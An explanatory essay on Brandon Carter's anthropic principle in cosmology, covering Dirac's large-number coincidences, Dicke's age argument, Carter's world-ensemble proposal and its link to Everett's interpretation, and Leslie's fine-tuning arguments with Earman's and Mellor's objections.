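# The world ensemble as an explanation: Carter's proposal and the dispute over anthropic prediction

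## Coincidences among large numbers and the three kinds of prediction

Anthropic reasoning in cosmology draws conclusions about the universe from the fact that it contains observers. Its modern form comes from Brandon Carter, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge. In the early 1970s he argued that physicists could have predicted several puzzling features of the universe before measuring them, by asking what conditions observers need. He added that such a prediction becomes an explanation if our universe belongs to a world ensemble, a collection of universes covering all conceivable combinations of initial conditions (the state in which a universe starts) and fundamental constants (numbers that the known laws of physics contain but do not explain). Physicists and philosophers have disputed this second claim ever since.

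Carter's interest in coincidences among very large numbers began with Hermann Bondi's textbook *Cosmology*, which listed three of them as evidence for theories that depart from ordinary physics. In *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974), Carter argued instead that ordinary physics and the hot big bang model suffice to predict all three. The coincidences were already known, so "predict" here means that a theorist could have derived them without observing them first.

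### Large numbers and Dirac's hypothesis

The Sun's mass in kilograms depends on a human choice of unit. To avoid this, Carter set Newton's gravitational constant, the speed of light and the quantum constant ħ all equal to one. Every mass then becomes a multiple of the Planck mass (about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ kg) and every time a multiple of the Planck time (about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds). In these units the proton's mass, mₚ, is about 7.7 × 10⁻²⁰. Its square is the gravitational coupling constant, about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, which measures how strongly two protons attract each other by gravity. The corresponding number for electricity is 1/137. Gravity between protons is therefore about 10³⁶ times weaker than the electric force, and it dominates in stars and planets only because their electric charges cancel.

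Numbers of this size also appear in cosmology. Dirac (1937), in *The Cosmological Constants*, noted that the electric force between an electron and a proton is about 10³⁹ times the gravitational force between them. He got about the same number when he divided the age of the universe, which astronomers then put at two billion years, by a unit of time made from atomic constants. Dirac did not believe this was an accident. The force ratio would have to grow with the age of the universe for the two numbers to stay equal, so he concluded that gravity weakens in inverse proportion to time. The number of protons in the universe, about 10⁷⁸, is roughly the square of the other two numbers, so by the same logic it should increase as the square of the age.

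A year later, in *A new basis for cosmology*, Dirac dropped the idea of new protons but kept the weakening of gravity. He also stated the general rule he later named the large numbers hypothesis, that a simple mathematical relation connects any two of the very large dimensionless numbers in nature. The rule implied a universe about 700 million years old, which is younger than the Earth. To resolve this conflict, Dirac supposed that radioactive decay, which geologists had used to date the Earth, was faster in the past. *The fundamental constants and their variation* puts the implied weakening of gravity at about one part in 10¹⁰ a year. Few physicists took up the idea at first. The 1938 paper had six citations by 1947, according to *Gravitation and the earth sciences* (2015).

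The agreement that impressed Dirac was only approximate. He conceded that a different atomic unit would shift it by a few powers of ten, which he thought harmless beside a number like 10³⁹. The age of the universe, now estimated at 13.8 billion years, is about 5 × 10⁴⁰ in the unit he chose, some twenty times the force ratio.

### The masses of stars

Stars vary widely in size and colour, but their masses all lie within one or two powers of ten of 1/mₚ², a little under two solar masses. A star therefore contains roughly 1/mₚ³, or 2 × 10⁵⁷, protons and neutrons. The German physicist Pascual Jordan noticed that the largest common stars contain about 10⁵⁹, close to the three-halves power of Dirac's cosmic ratio. He inferred that matter first came into being as ready-made stars, and that the state of the whole universe set their maximum size.

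Carter (1967) showed in an unpublished preprint, *The significance of numerical coincidences in nature*, that no such mechanism is necessary. Jordan had guessed the correct power of the correct number, but his explanation was wrong. If a ball of gas is much lighter than 1/mₚ², quantum-mechanical pressure halts its contraction and it ends as something like a planet. If it is more than about a hundred times heavier, its radiation pressure exceeds its gas pressure and it becomes unstable. A collapsing cloud therefore keeps breaking up or losing mass until the pieces fall within the permitted range. This range does not depend on how the star formed, which Carter thought fortunate because the theory of star formation was in a poor state.

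This derivation does not involve observers. In a 1970 talk at Princeton, Carter placed Jordan's coincidence in category I, which was for coincidences that existing physics explains completely. In the 1974 paper, he called the derivation a prediction of the traditional kind.

### The age of the universe

Dirac's own coincidence needs further explanation. If gravity has a constant strength, the two large numbers agree only during a limited stretch of cosmic history. Our living during that stretch would look suspicious if we were alive at a random moment, so Dirac supposed that the numbers always agree. Robert Dicke, a Princeton physicist who worked on experimental tests of gravity, noticed that Dirac had assumed, without saying so, that the moment is random, and he rejected that assumption.

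In *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, a history of the subject, Bettini regards a lecture Dicke gave in Washington in April 1958 as the clearest statement of the argument. Dicke assumed a universe that begins with only hydrogen. Stars have to make the heavier elements and scatter them before a planet like the Earth can form, and Dicke guessed that this takes at least a billion years. He put the upper limit very roughly at 10¹⁴ years, because stars burn out. A star ten times heavier than the Sun uses up its fuel quickly, one a tenth as heavy lasts perhaps a hundred times as long as the Sun, and anything much smaller never ignites. Creatures who need planets and a hot star can therefore measure the age of the universe only between those two times, and will always find it comparable with the lifetime of a star. In 1961 Dicke published a mathematical version in a letter to *Nature*, which made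 the argument famous.

Carter's version of the calculation takes a star somewhat larger than the Sun, with a mass of about 1/mₚ². Light leaks out of it at a rate that depends on how strongly free electrons scatter it. Divide the star's entire mass-energy by that rate and the lifetime comes to e⁴(mₚ/mₑ)² × 1/mₚ³, where e² is the 1/137 of electricity and mₑ is the mass of the electron. The factor in front is about 180. Nuclear burning releases only about a hundredth of the mass-energy, which roughly cancels the 180 and leaves

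t ~ 1/mₚ³

for the lifetime of the star, and hence for the present age of the universe. The expansion rate H (the speed at which galaxies recede divided by their distance) is roughly one over the age, so H ~ mₚ³. That is the second coincidence in Carter's paper, and it amounts to Dirac's: divide the age by the proton's natural unit of time, 1/mₚ, and the answer is 1/mₚ², the inverse of the gravitational coupling constant.

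With the measured proton mass, the formula 1/mₚ³ gives about 2 × 10⁵⁷ Planck times, or just under four million years. The observed age of the universe is 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times, so the estimate is too small by a factor of between three and four thousand. It is acceptable only because Carter asks for agreement "within a few powers of ten". Four million years is a fair figure for the heaviest stars, which shine about as brightly as a stable star can, but the Sun is far dimmer for its mass and lasts about ten billion years. (*Varying Alpha* (2009) gives 10¹⁰ years beside essentially the same formula, which is right for the Sun but is not what the formula yields.) Dicke's argument is therefore more accurate in words, using real stellar lifetimes, than in Carter's algebra. The algebra is useful for showing why an age of around 10⁶⁰ Planck times, rather than 10³⁰ or 10⁹⁰, goes with gravity as weak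 as ours.

The lower end of Dicke's interval is firmer than the upper, because before stars had made carbon and oxygen there was nothing to build an observer from. Small red stars will still be shining when the universe is many times its present age. Carter claimed only that they will be few and weak, which makes an age like ours likely but not inevitable. Dirac challenged the upper end in a reply printed directly after Dicke's letter. He admitted that he had no decisive argument against it, but he preferred his own hypothesis because it let habitable planets exist indefinitely, so that life need never end. Carter later called this wishful thinking, and it is hard to disagree. Dirac also used Dicke's style of reasoning himself. His theory made gravity stronger in the past, which would have overheated the Sun. According to *Varying Alpha*, he defended the theory in 1967 in letters to the physicist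 George Gamow by supposing that the Sun had picked up matter on its way round the galaxy in exactly the way needed to cancel the effect.

In 1970 Carter put Dicke's result in category II, which covers coincidences whose explanation is straightforward but must take account of our position as observers.

### Density and expansion rate

The remaining coincidence is that the density of matter in the universe, ρ, is about equal to the square of the expansion rate, H. General relativity relates both to the curvature of space, K, and, numerical factors aside, H² equals ρ minus K. In the analogy of a ball thrown upwards, H² corresponds to the energy of the ball's motion, ρ to the pull of gravity, and K to whether the ball will fall back (positive) or escape (negative). If K is small, ρ and H² have to match, so the puzzle is why curvature is still no larger than density after billions of years. Expansion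 dilutes matter faster than it flattens space, so curvature grows relative to density and must have started out extremely small by comparison.

Density and curvature both change as the universe expands, so Carter worked with two ratios that stay constant. One is κ, the curvature divided by the square of the temperature T of the background radiation. The other is η, the number of protons and neutrons per unit volume divided by T³, which measures how much matter there is relative to radiation. He then asked which values of κ would allow observers to exist.

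If κ is positive, the universe expands until the effect of curvature equals that of density, and then it collapses. Its total lifetime is about ηmₚ/κ^(3/2). Observers need that lifetime to be at least as long as the life of a star, 1/mₚ³, so κ³ can be no greater than about η²mₚ⁸.

Negative curvature causes the opposite problem, since too much of it keeps matter from collapsing into galaxies. On the standard account, galaxies grow from slight irregularities in the early gas. While the gas is hot, radiation pressure prevents this growth. Once the gas has cooled enough for electrons and nuclei to combine, a slightly denser patch can begin to slow its expansion and eventually recollapse, but only if its gravity outweighs the energy of the expansion. If negative curvature is already comparable with density by then, the patch thins out along with everything else. Carter's limit is that −κ must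 stay well below e⁴mₑ × ηmₚ. How far below depends on the size of the first irregularities, since fainter ones need longer to grow. Without galaxies there would presumably be no stars, and therefore no observers.

Together the two limits keep the curvature no larger, in order of magnitude, than the density at the age when observers live, so ρ ~ H². The number of protons that Dirac had found so striking also follows. The region we can see has a radius of about 1/H, so a density of H² gives it a total mass of about 1/H, and dividing by mₚ gives 1/mₚ⁴, the inverse square of the gravitational coupling constant. Dirac had taken this number as a sign that the number of protons increases over time. According to *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016), later physicists interpreted it as the number of protons in the observable part of the universe, which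 also increases in the standard theory.

Carter himself pointed out a gap in the derivation, because it works only if η is not vastly greater than the value astronomers measure. The measured η² is close to mₚ (within a factor of four on current figures), which is well within what the derivation allows. But Carter had no explanation for this closeness and thought it a much more striking coincidence than the one he had just derived.

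Like Dicke's argument, the argument about curvature starts from the needs of observers. But it restricts κ, a property of the whole universe at every date, whereas Dicke's restricts the date at which we are alive. Carter reserved category III for cases like this, in which no direct physical explanation is available but a theorist could still have predicted the value or range of a fundamental parameter because observers could not exist otherwise.

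### The weak and strong principles

Carter gave the talk behind the 1974 paper in Cracow in September 1973, at a meeting that coincided with celebrations of the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth. He used the occasion to complain that some cosmologists had taken Copernicus's lesson too far. They had gone from the sound assumption that the Earth is not at the centre of things to assuming that our situation is not special in any way, in space or time. Carter (1983) explained that he had wanted a position between old-fashioned human self-importance and this equally unjustified opposite.

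Dicke's argument falls under the *weak anthropic principle*, which holds that our location in the universe, in time as well as space, is "necessarily privileged" in one respect, since observers have to be able to exist there, and that cosmologists must allow for this. Carter introduced the *strong anthropic principle* for arguments like the one about curvature. It holds that the universe, including its basic constants, "must be such as to admit the creation of observers" at some point in its history. He called it the more questionable of the two.

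The word "must" in Carter's principle has caused much confusion. Lewis and Barnes (2021), in *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"*, compare it to the "must" in "there is frost on the ground, so it must be cold outside", which marks an inference and does not mean that frost makes the air cold. Likewise, Carter's principle does not mean that observers bring about the constants of physics or that anyone arranged the constants for their benefit. Carter glossed the principle with a play on Descartes, *cogito ergo mundus talis est* ("I think, therefore the world is such as it is"). The word "anthropic" added to the confusion, and Carter came to regret it, because it suggests that the principle is about human beings when any intelligent observer would do.

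In 1986 John Barrow and Frank Tipler published *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, an influential book that used Carter's terms "weak" and "strong" differently. Their weak principle says that all observed physical quantities take values restricted by the requirement that carbon-based life can evolve somewhere and that the universe is old enough for it to have done so. This covers the constants of physics as well as our location, so it merges Carter's two principles. Commentators disagree about their strong principle. Ellis (2018), in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*, finds it essentially the same as Carter's. Lewis and Barnes object that Barrow and Tipler turned an inference into a speculation, since the readings they offered for "must" include a designer and the idea that observers are necessary to bring the universe into being.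 The wording is close to Carter's, and the difference lies in what the book allows it to mean. Barrow and Tipler also proposed a final anthropic principle, absent from Carter's paper, which says that intelligent information-processing has to arise and will then never die out. Bettini's history dates the fashion for reading purpose into the principle mainly from Barrow and Tipler's book, with the physicist John Wheeler as the chief earlier exception. From here on, "weak" and "strong" have Carter's meanings.

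Carter thought the two principles differ in how much they explain. A prediction from the weak principle, he wrote, can amount to a complete physical explanation. The universe passes through a long series of ages, and observers can live in only some of them, which fully explains why we find the age we do. A prediction from the strong principle leaves a physicist dissatisfied even when the derivation is rigorous, because a deeper theory may still account for the same fact. Carter's example was a theory of gravity built on Ernst Mach's ideas about inertia, which would make the curvature exactly zero whether or not anybody was there to measure it. He proposed a world ensemble, which he called a last resort, so that the constants would take a range of actual values, just as the universe passes through a range of ages in Dicke's argument.

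Whether it can do so depends on whether the curvature argument explains why space is so nearly flat, which more exact calculation would not settle. The argument is that observers exist and could not exist if space were much more curved, so space is not much more curved. This inference is sound, just as it is sound to infer cold from frost.

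## Carter's proposal that an ensemble of universes turns predictions into explanations

The curvature argument lets us infer from the existence of observers that space is nearly flat, but it doesn't explain why, just as frost lets us infer cold weather without explaining it. Observers appeared billions of years after the curvature of space took its value, so they cannot have caused it. Carter thought that a world ensemble would provide the missing explanation. If universes of every curvature exist and only the nearly flat ones can contain observers, then every observer will see nearly flat space, and the flatness of our own universe needs no further explanation.

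Carter made this proposal in the 13-page typescript of his 1970 Princeton talk and again in the last part of the 1974 paper. He never published the typescript, but Bettini quotes it at length. The argument is nearly the same in the typescript and the paper, but Carter recommended it much less warmly in 1974.

### Where the idea came from

The date of the idea is uncertain. According to Bettini, the ensemble first appears in the 1970 typescript. Ellis puts it two years earlier, in a 1968 preprint that fewer people saw than the 1967 one. He cites a reference to it in a 1973 paper by the Cambridge physicists C. B. Collins and Stephen Hawking. Carter's recollection fits Bettini's date better. In a postscript added to the 1967 preprint forty years later, he wrote that he had planned a second part on cosmology but merged it into the Princeton notes instead. He did not mention a 1968 preprint. An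 intermediate draft with few readers would reconcile the two accounts.

Speculation about many worlds is older than either date. In 1895 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann wanted to explain why the world around us is so far from thermal equilibrium, the state in which temperatures have evened out and nothing more happens. He suggested that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium but so large that regions like ours arise in it by chance, and that life exists only in such regions. Boltzmann's regions differ in their condition but share the same physics. According to Bettini, Carter added the idea that the constants of physics differ from one universe to another but stay fixed throughout each universe's history.

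Bettini also suggests that Carter probably got the idea mainly from Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum theory, to which Carter appealed in both texts. Another likely source is a series of lectures that the biologist Charles Pantin gave in Cambridge in the early 1960s, which the astronomer Martin Rees remembers attending with Carter. Pantin remarked that if our universe were one of an indefinite number with varying properties, its fitness for life might have an explanation analogous to natural selection.

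### The argument in steps

In the 1970 typescript Carter described a category III prediction as a demonstration that a feature is common to every universe in which observers could exist. He called these universes the cognizable subset of the ensemble. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. There is a world ensemble, whose members cover every combination of initial conditions and fundamental constants.
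2. Observers can exist only in some of its members, the cognizable subset.
3. Every member of the cognizable subset has feature F.
4. Our universe contains observers, so it belongs to the cognizable subset.
5. Therefore our universe has feature F.

Carter (2007), in *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning*, used the force that binds atomic nuclei as his prototype. In the simplest theory, a particle called the pion carries this force, and the pion's mass limits the force's range. To hold a proton and a neutron together, the strength of the force, on the scale Carter used, must be at least about twice the ratio of the pion's mass to the proton's. That ratio is about 1/7 and the measured strength is about 2/7, so the force is barely strong enough. If it were rather weaker, hydrogen would be the only element and presumably there would be no life. Here F is a nuclear force strong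 enough to bind nuclei, and the universes in the ensemble where the force is too weak have no observers.

Steps 2 to 4 entail the conclusion, and Carter used only these steps when he predicted the curvature. Step 1 adds a range of actual values. Dicke's argument, which Carter considered a complete explanation, already had such a range because the universe passes through many ages. In the standard theory, however, the curvature constant κ has a single value, and other values are only hypothetical. If the ensemble exists, every value of κ occurs in some universe.

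Carter's remarks on a short-lived universe show how much weight he put on this difference. Dicke had not considered that a closed universe might already be near the end of its life when its stars have made the elements observers need. Observers could exist in such a universe, but its expansion rate would no longer match its age. Carter judged this case intrinsically less likely because the universe's total lifetime, and not just our date within it, would have to fall in a narrow range. In making that judgment, he was already comparing our universe with others that might have existed, two pages before he introduced the ensemble.

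The philosopher of science John Earman does not accept that Dicke's argument explains anything. In *The Sap Also Rises*, Earman (1987) compares it to a point about fishing. If a net cannot hold fish shorter than six inches, a catch of longer fish is poor evidence that the sea contains no short ones. This point corrects a bad inference about the sea but does not explain the size of any fish. If Earman is right, the ensemble could make the curvature argument as good as Dicke's without making it an explanation.

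Step 3 is also much harder to establish than Carter's examples suggest. The ensemble contains all combinations of constants, so F has to hold in every combination that allows observers. The curvature argument varies κ while the other constants keep their measured values, and Carter conceded that it fails if there is vastly more matter relative to radiation than in our universe. It therefore shows only that universes otherwise like ours must be nearly flat if they contain observers, not that every cognizable universe is nearly flat. In 1970 Carter hoped that physicists would eventually find the cognizable subset to be "so closely circumscribed" that the main constants had to lie very close to their observed values, though he admitted that this was a very hard task.

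### A feature of most universes with observers

Even a successful argument of this kind usually yields only a limit. When Wheeler asked Dirac in 1972 what he thought of Carter's explanation, Dirac answered that the very big number still needed explaining. This was a fair objection, because even if planets could not form under much stronger gravity, as Carter suspected, that would not explain why gravity is not far weaker.

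To get more than a limit, Carter allowed for a statistical version of the argument. It requires a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each part of the ensemble:

1. There is a world ensemble with a measure.
2. Observers can exist only in the cognizable subset, whose total weight is greater than zero.
3. Universes with feature F make up most of that weight.
4. Our universe belongs to the cognizable subset, and we have no reason to think it an unusual member.
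5. Therefore our universe probably has feature F.

Step 3 requires the ratio μ(F and C)/μ(C) to be close to one, where μ is the measure and C is the cognizable subset. Earman uses the same ratio to write the argument. Carter did not state the second half of step 4, but the inference depends on it, because a universe can belong to a set without resembling most of its members.

For gravity, Carter supposed that the measure favours constants of moderate size. Most cognizable universes would then have gravity about as strong as observers can tolerate, and we should expect the strength we measure. At the end of the Princeton talk he suggested a new category IV for explanations of this type, in which gravity would have "the least extreme value compatible with the existence of observers". The quality of the explanation depends on the measure, and Carter had no independent argument for the one he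 chose.

The statistical version also brings out a distinction that Carter made only in 1970, not in the 1974 paper. A universe is cognizable if its constants would allow observers, whether or not any ever appear. The *cognate subset* contains only the cognizable universes in which observers actually occur. Membership depends on detailed local conditions as well as on constants, and Carter thought it was not feasible in practice to work out which universes qualify.

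This omission does not affect the first version of the argument, because whatever is true of every cognizable universe is true of every cognate one, but it can undermine the statistical version. Imagine ten cognizable universes of equal weight, nine of which have F. Suppose life starts in only one of those nine, and also in the universe without F. Then 90 per cent of the cognizable universes have F, but only half of the cognate ones do. Since we know that our universe is cognate, the right figure for us is one half.

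### From automatic explanation to last resort

In 1970 Carter wrote that a willingness to adopt the ensemble would raise all category III predictions "automatically to the status of genuine explanations". In 1974 he called the same step "always philosophically possible", but only "as a last resort, when no stronger physical argument is available".

In both texts, Carter makes the explanation conditional on accepting the ensemble and ends by saying that everything depends on one's attitude to it. But he became more hopeful about the alternative, which is to derive the constants from a deeper theory, and the ensemble became a fallback. According to Bettini, Carter argued in 1970 that a completely satisfactory derivation of all the main constants was largely an illusory aim, partly because nobody could draw a sharp line between global and local parameters. In 1974 he said that he would personally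 be happier with such a derivation, and that he saw no reason to despair of a conventional explanation even for the weakness of gravity.

Carter also treated the measure differently. In the typescript he made it part of the definition of the ensemble, and called the choice of one a "deep problem" that physicists could largely bypass by looking for features common to all cognizable universes. In the 1974 paper he defined the ensemble without a measure, and only the statistical version requires one. The later approach is tidier because it shows which conclusions hold even if nobody ever finds a measure.

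### Everett's branches

Carter expected resistance to the idea of many universes, only one of which we can ever know, so he pointed out that many physicists had already accepted something similar.

Quantum theory describes a system by a state vector, which can combine alternatives that nobody ever sees together. In Erwin Schrödinger's example, a cat shut in a box with a device that may kill it enters a combination of alive and dead. On the traditional account, the state vector collapses to one alternative when somebody looks. Everett proposed in 1957 that no collapse takes place and that both alternatives continue, one with an observer who sees a live cat and the other with an observer who sees a dead one. Bryce DeWitt later popularised this as the many-worlds interpretation.

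In 1970 Carter called Everett's interpretation of quantum theory the only one that makes sense for cosmology, where the system is the entire universe. In 1974 he wrote that the logic of quantum theory virtually forces this interpretation on us, and that the world ensemble "does not really go very much further". Earman sees why this would appeal to Carter, who had introduced anthropic reasoning to defend orthodox physics against innovations such as Dirac's. A vast collection of unseen universes looks like a bigger innovation than Dirac's, but if quantum theory already includes those universes, Carter can use the ensemble without departing from orthodox physics.

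Carter's proposal requires universes with different constants of physics, but Everett's branches differ only in what happens in them. Carter addressed this in the discussion after his Cracow talk, when a listener named Icke asked why anything in nature has to be constant. He suggested treating each constant as an operator, the mathematical object that represents a measurable quantity in quantum theory. The strength of gravity could then differ between branches, as the health of the cat does. To keep it fixed within a universe, he would add a superselection rule, which makes the operator commute with the operators for all other physical quantities. In practice, this means that no physical process can change the constant's value. Physicists already accepted a rule of this type for the total electric charge of the universe.

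This suggestion extends the ensemble well beyond Everett's. His branches arise because ordinary physical processes turn a single state into a combination of alternatives, but Carter's rule forbids any process from turning a universe with one set of constants into a combination of universes with different sets. The variety would have to be present in the state vector from the beginning, and Everett's reasons for rejecting collapse don't support that assumption.

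Earman's own objections concern the interpretation itself. He reports that philosophers and physicists at a recent symposium could not agree on whether it works or even on what it says. He also dismisses the argument from cosmology, whose advocates claim that collapse requires an observer outside the system and that nobody can stand outside the universe. On the traditional account, an observer can be outside the system without being somewhere else in space. It is enough that the ordinary equation for the state vector does not correctly describe the observer and the object together.

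Earman then asks what the splitting of worlds would involve. If the cat carried an electric charge and split into two cats in the same space, an observer should feel the force of both charges, but nobody does. Space-time would therefore have to divide into disconnected sheets, and no advocate had described what makes it divide, or where and when. Finally, even if the state vector of the universe did combine all the universes of the ensemble, each would have a coefficient that fixes its probability. Earman sees no reason, short of design, why these coefficients should produce the right probabilities.

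The objection about coefficients applies to the statistical version of Carter's argument. The version about features common to all cognizable universes requires only that at least one such universe have a nonzero coefficient. The objection about splitting assumes that worlds literally split. Carter (2011), in *Classical Anthropic Everett model*, later blamed this objection on Everett's poor choice of the word "branches". On his reading, the number of worlds never changes, and observation only sorts them more finely.

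Carter nevertheless came to share some of Earman's dissatisfaction. Carter (2003), in *Anthropic interpretation of quantum theory*, described Everett's doctrine as "intrinsically self contradictory if taken too literally" and too ambiguous to mean much otherwise. Everett had called all branches equally real but gave them unequal weights, without saying what a weight could be other than a probability. Carter (2004), in *Micro-Anthropic Principle for Quantum theory*, also doubted that the universe as a whole has a state vector. He saw no reason to expect physicists ever to reach a final, all-embracing system, and compared the search for one to chasing a will-o'-the-wisp. The ensemble he had sketched in 1970 and 1974 was a single state vector for the whole universe.

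### A test for the ensemble

Carter closed the 1974 paper with a criterion for taking the ensemble seriously. He recommended that physicists systematically work out the limits that the existence of observers places on the constants. If they could always find strict limits, and if attempts to derive the same constants from deeper mathematics kept failing, this would count as evidence for the ensemble "even if one did not like it".

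Neither condition would be enough alone. Even if observers could exist only within strict limits, a deeper theory might fix constants that happen to fall within them. If attempts to derive the constants fail, they might still have no explanation at all. The demand for strict limits also means that the ensemble explanation could fail, since selection by observers cannot explain the value of a constant that does not affect them.

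Carter's 1967 list of constants contains such a case. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, has nearly the same mass as the pion. Carter noted the coincidence but thought that the muon's mass did not matter to large-scale phenomena under normal conditions. If so, the existence of observers sets no strict limit on that mass, and the ensemble fails the criterion as Carter worded it. He could have restricted the criterion to constants that matter to stars, planets and chemistry, but the criterion would then be much easier to meet.

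By 2007 Carter thought that attempts to derive the constants had gone badly. After half a century, physicists still could not calculate them, and newer theories of the nuclear force had only added more adjustable quantities. Carter reported more interest than ever in the strong principle, and used it himself in a new argument about the weakness of gravity. He said such explanations had been out of fashion because there was no plausible mechanism by which constants could vary. In his view, string theory and the discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating changed that.

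### Carter's doubts and the rule of 2004

By 1983, Carter had lost much of his confidence in the ensemble. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter 1983), he called it "hypothetical (and not particularly plausible)" and declined to defend the strong principle as firmly as he thought the weak one deserved. He noted that future unified theories might leave no constants free to vary, and that even if some remained free, unknown forms of life might flourish at values that would rule out our own. He also classed applications of the strong principle as a humbler kind of scientific work, "merely explicative rather than predictive", whereas in 1970 he had ranked explanation above prediction.

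At a conference in Venice in 1988, Carter went further. According to Bettini, he said after a talk on many universes that he now found his old views on both the strong principle and the ensemble antiquated. In another discussion at the meeting, he explained that if the fine-structure constant (about 1/137, a measure of the strength of the electromagnetic force) had been different, he guessed other mechanisms might have done the same jobs just as well. "Strong anthropic proposal" would therefore be a better name than "principle". This doubt applies to the argument whether or not other universes exist, because if the guess is right, the cognizable subset is larger and more varied than Carter had assumed, and its members have fewer features in common.

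Carter kept the anthropic principle as a rule for assigning prior probabilities, the probabilities one gives to the possibilities before taking the evidence into account. He presented it this way in *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, a talk of June 2004. The rule concerns where in the universe one should expect to find oneself. Under what he called the ubiquity principle, every region of space and time is equally likely, which Dirac had assumed without noticing. Under the autocentric principle, only one's actual situation has any probability, so nothing follows about the rest of the universe. The anthropic principle instead spreads the probability evenly over all observers sufficiently like ourselves, including any extraterrestrials of comparable intelligence.

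The weak version of the rule covers the observers in one model of the universe, while the strong version covers those in an ensemble of models with different constants. Carter noted that the strong version would be unnecessary if all the constants followed from a fundamental theory. It also differs from his statistical argument of 1974, which assigned weights to universes. Under the 2004 rule, a universe is weighted in proportion to its observers, so one that could have had observers but has none has no weight. The rule therefore depends on the cognate subset, which Carter had put aside as unfeasible.

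In his 2011 paper Carter applied a refined form of this rule to Everett's worlds, which he now accepted as an approximation if combined with a rule about observers. His example was a real boy, G, who played Russian roulette at about 15 and survived, while his elder brother B looked on. In his version the revolver has five chambers, so G dies in a fifth of the worlds. G lives to about 90 in the rest, and B lives to about 90 in every world. The refined rule gives equal weight to each year of adult human experience. B has 90 years in every world and G has an average of 75, so a person is 20 per cent more likely to find himself B than G. Someone who finds himself B has a 20 per cent chance of being in a world where G dies young. For someone who finds himself G the chance is only 4 per cent, because those worlds contain so few of G's years.

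In this model every world develops in a fixed way, and only one's identity is left to chance. The rule gives the proportions in which the brothers' experiences occur, but it doesn't specify whether all of them really occur or only a sample in the same proportions. Carter thought no scientific observation could show which is true.

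## The case that selection explains what observers see

Carter's example of the two brothers concerns whose life a person finds himself living. Defenders of the ensemble similarly ask why observers find themselves in a universe that permits life, rather than why this universe permits life. Other universes may help answer their question if universes vary and only some contain observers. They don't help explain why this universe permits life, because they have no effect on the curvature of our space or the strength of our forces.

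The astronomer Fred Hoyle had already made this change in the 1960s. Stars produce both carbon and oxygen in quantity only because certain energy levels of the two nuclei have suitable values, and Hoyle wondered whether those values differ from place to place. In *Numerical Coincidences and 'Tuning' in Cosmology*, Rees quotes Hoyle's suggestion that creatures like us, who depend on a balance between the two elements, could live only in regions where the levels allow that balance. Rees finds the idea more attractive now than it was then, if it is applied to whole universes instead of regions.

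John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, worked out the fullest defence in papers from 1982 onwards, including *Anthropic Explanations in Cosmology* (1986), and then in a book, *Universes* (1989). *Universes* argues against the view that our universe's fitness for life needs no explanation because nobody could have observed anything else. Leslie did not argue that the ensemble must be real, and thought that God might explain this fitness about as well.

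### When a fact needs explaining

Suppose you catch a fish 23.2576 inches long. Every fish has some length, so this seems to need no explanation. Then you discover that your tackle can hold only fish of that length, to within one part in a million. You would now suspect that the lake contains millions of fish of different lengths, or that somebody who wanted you to catch a fish put one of the right length there. You would not believe that the lake held only one fish, which happened to be the right length.

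The catch was just as improbable before you examined the tackle, but now you can think of hypotheses that would make it likely. Leslie concludes that, in general, the chief reason for thinking a fact needs explaining is that one glimpses a tidy way to explain it. Another of his examples is a poker hand of eight, six, five, four and three, which looks worthless until you remember that you agreed to play a version of the game in which it wins, with a million dollars at stake. The hand is as likely as any other under fair dealing, but much more likely if your opponent cheats.

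The rule answers a common objection to anthropic arguments. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, whom Nick Bostrom quotes in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, remarked that something has to happen, and that any complex outcome looks absurdly unlikely afterwards. The same is true of poker hands, but that would be a poor reason to ignore signs of cheating. The rule establishes only that some explanation is needed, however, and Leslie points out that the first one to come to mind may be wrong.

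The fish example also shows why Leslie insists that the other universes actually exist. If yours was the only fish in the lake, it does not help explain the catch to point out that the tackle would have rejected nearly all the lengths the fish might have had. Carter's curvature argument has the same problem without the ensemble, because the universes with more curvature are then only possibilities.

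### The firing squad

Leslie's best-known story is about the kind of fact that we had to observe if we were to observe anything. Fifty sharpshooters fire at a condemned man, and they all miss. He could reason that if they had not all missed, he would not be there to think about it, and look for no further explanation. Leslie considers this inadequate, because the man's survival still needs an explanation even though he could not observe anything without it. The man should conclude that the sharpshooters like him, unless there are a huge number of firing squads and he is one of the rare survivors. In the cosmological case, God corresponds to the friendly sharpshooters and the ensemble to the many squads.

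The friendly sharpshooters seem the better hypothesis, since they would make this man's survival likely, while the existence of other squads would not. Leslie found this argument strong but was not persuaded, because a parallel case suggested the opposite. Suppose we are the only intelligent beings in our galaxy. We could assume that every galaxy had a 30 per cent chance of producing such beings, which would make their appearance here unsurprising. Or we could assume only a 30 per cent chance that they would appear at least once, somewhere among several hundred billion galaxies. Leslie was content with the second assumption, because whichever galaxy they appeared in would be "here" to them. He tentatively concluded that God has no clear advantage over the ensemble as an explanation.

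Hugh Mellor, a philosopher at Cambridge, objected in *Too Many Universes* (2003) that Leslie's story is persuasive because of what we know about firing squads. Trained marksmen who aim at a man have a high chance of hitting him, so it is surprising if they all miss. A swarm of bullets that was simply there among the initial conditions of the universe would be different. Nothing would have come before the swarm to give it any chance of hitting or missing, so if it missed, Mellor thinks, there would be nothing to explain. This follows from his general view that physical probabilities depend on earlier conditions. In Wilson's (2024) restatement of Leslie's story, survival supports the hypothesis of some unknown factor because survival had a very low objective chance, and our universe's fitness for life supports design in the same way only if the relevant parameters also had a very low objective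 chance.

Mellor's objection applies to initial conditions such as the curvature of space, but it may not apply to the constants. Leslie drew on theories in which a single force split into several as the early universe cooled. The strengths of the resulting forces depended on the value of a field, which was perhaps set at random. If it was, those strengths had physical chances, just as the outcome of a marksman's shot does.

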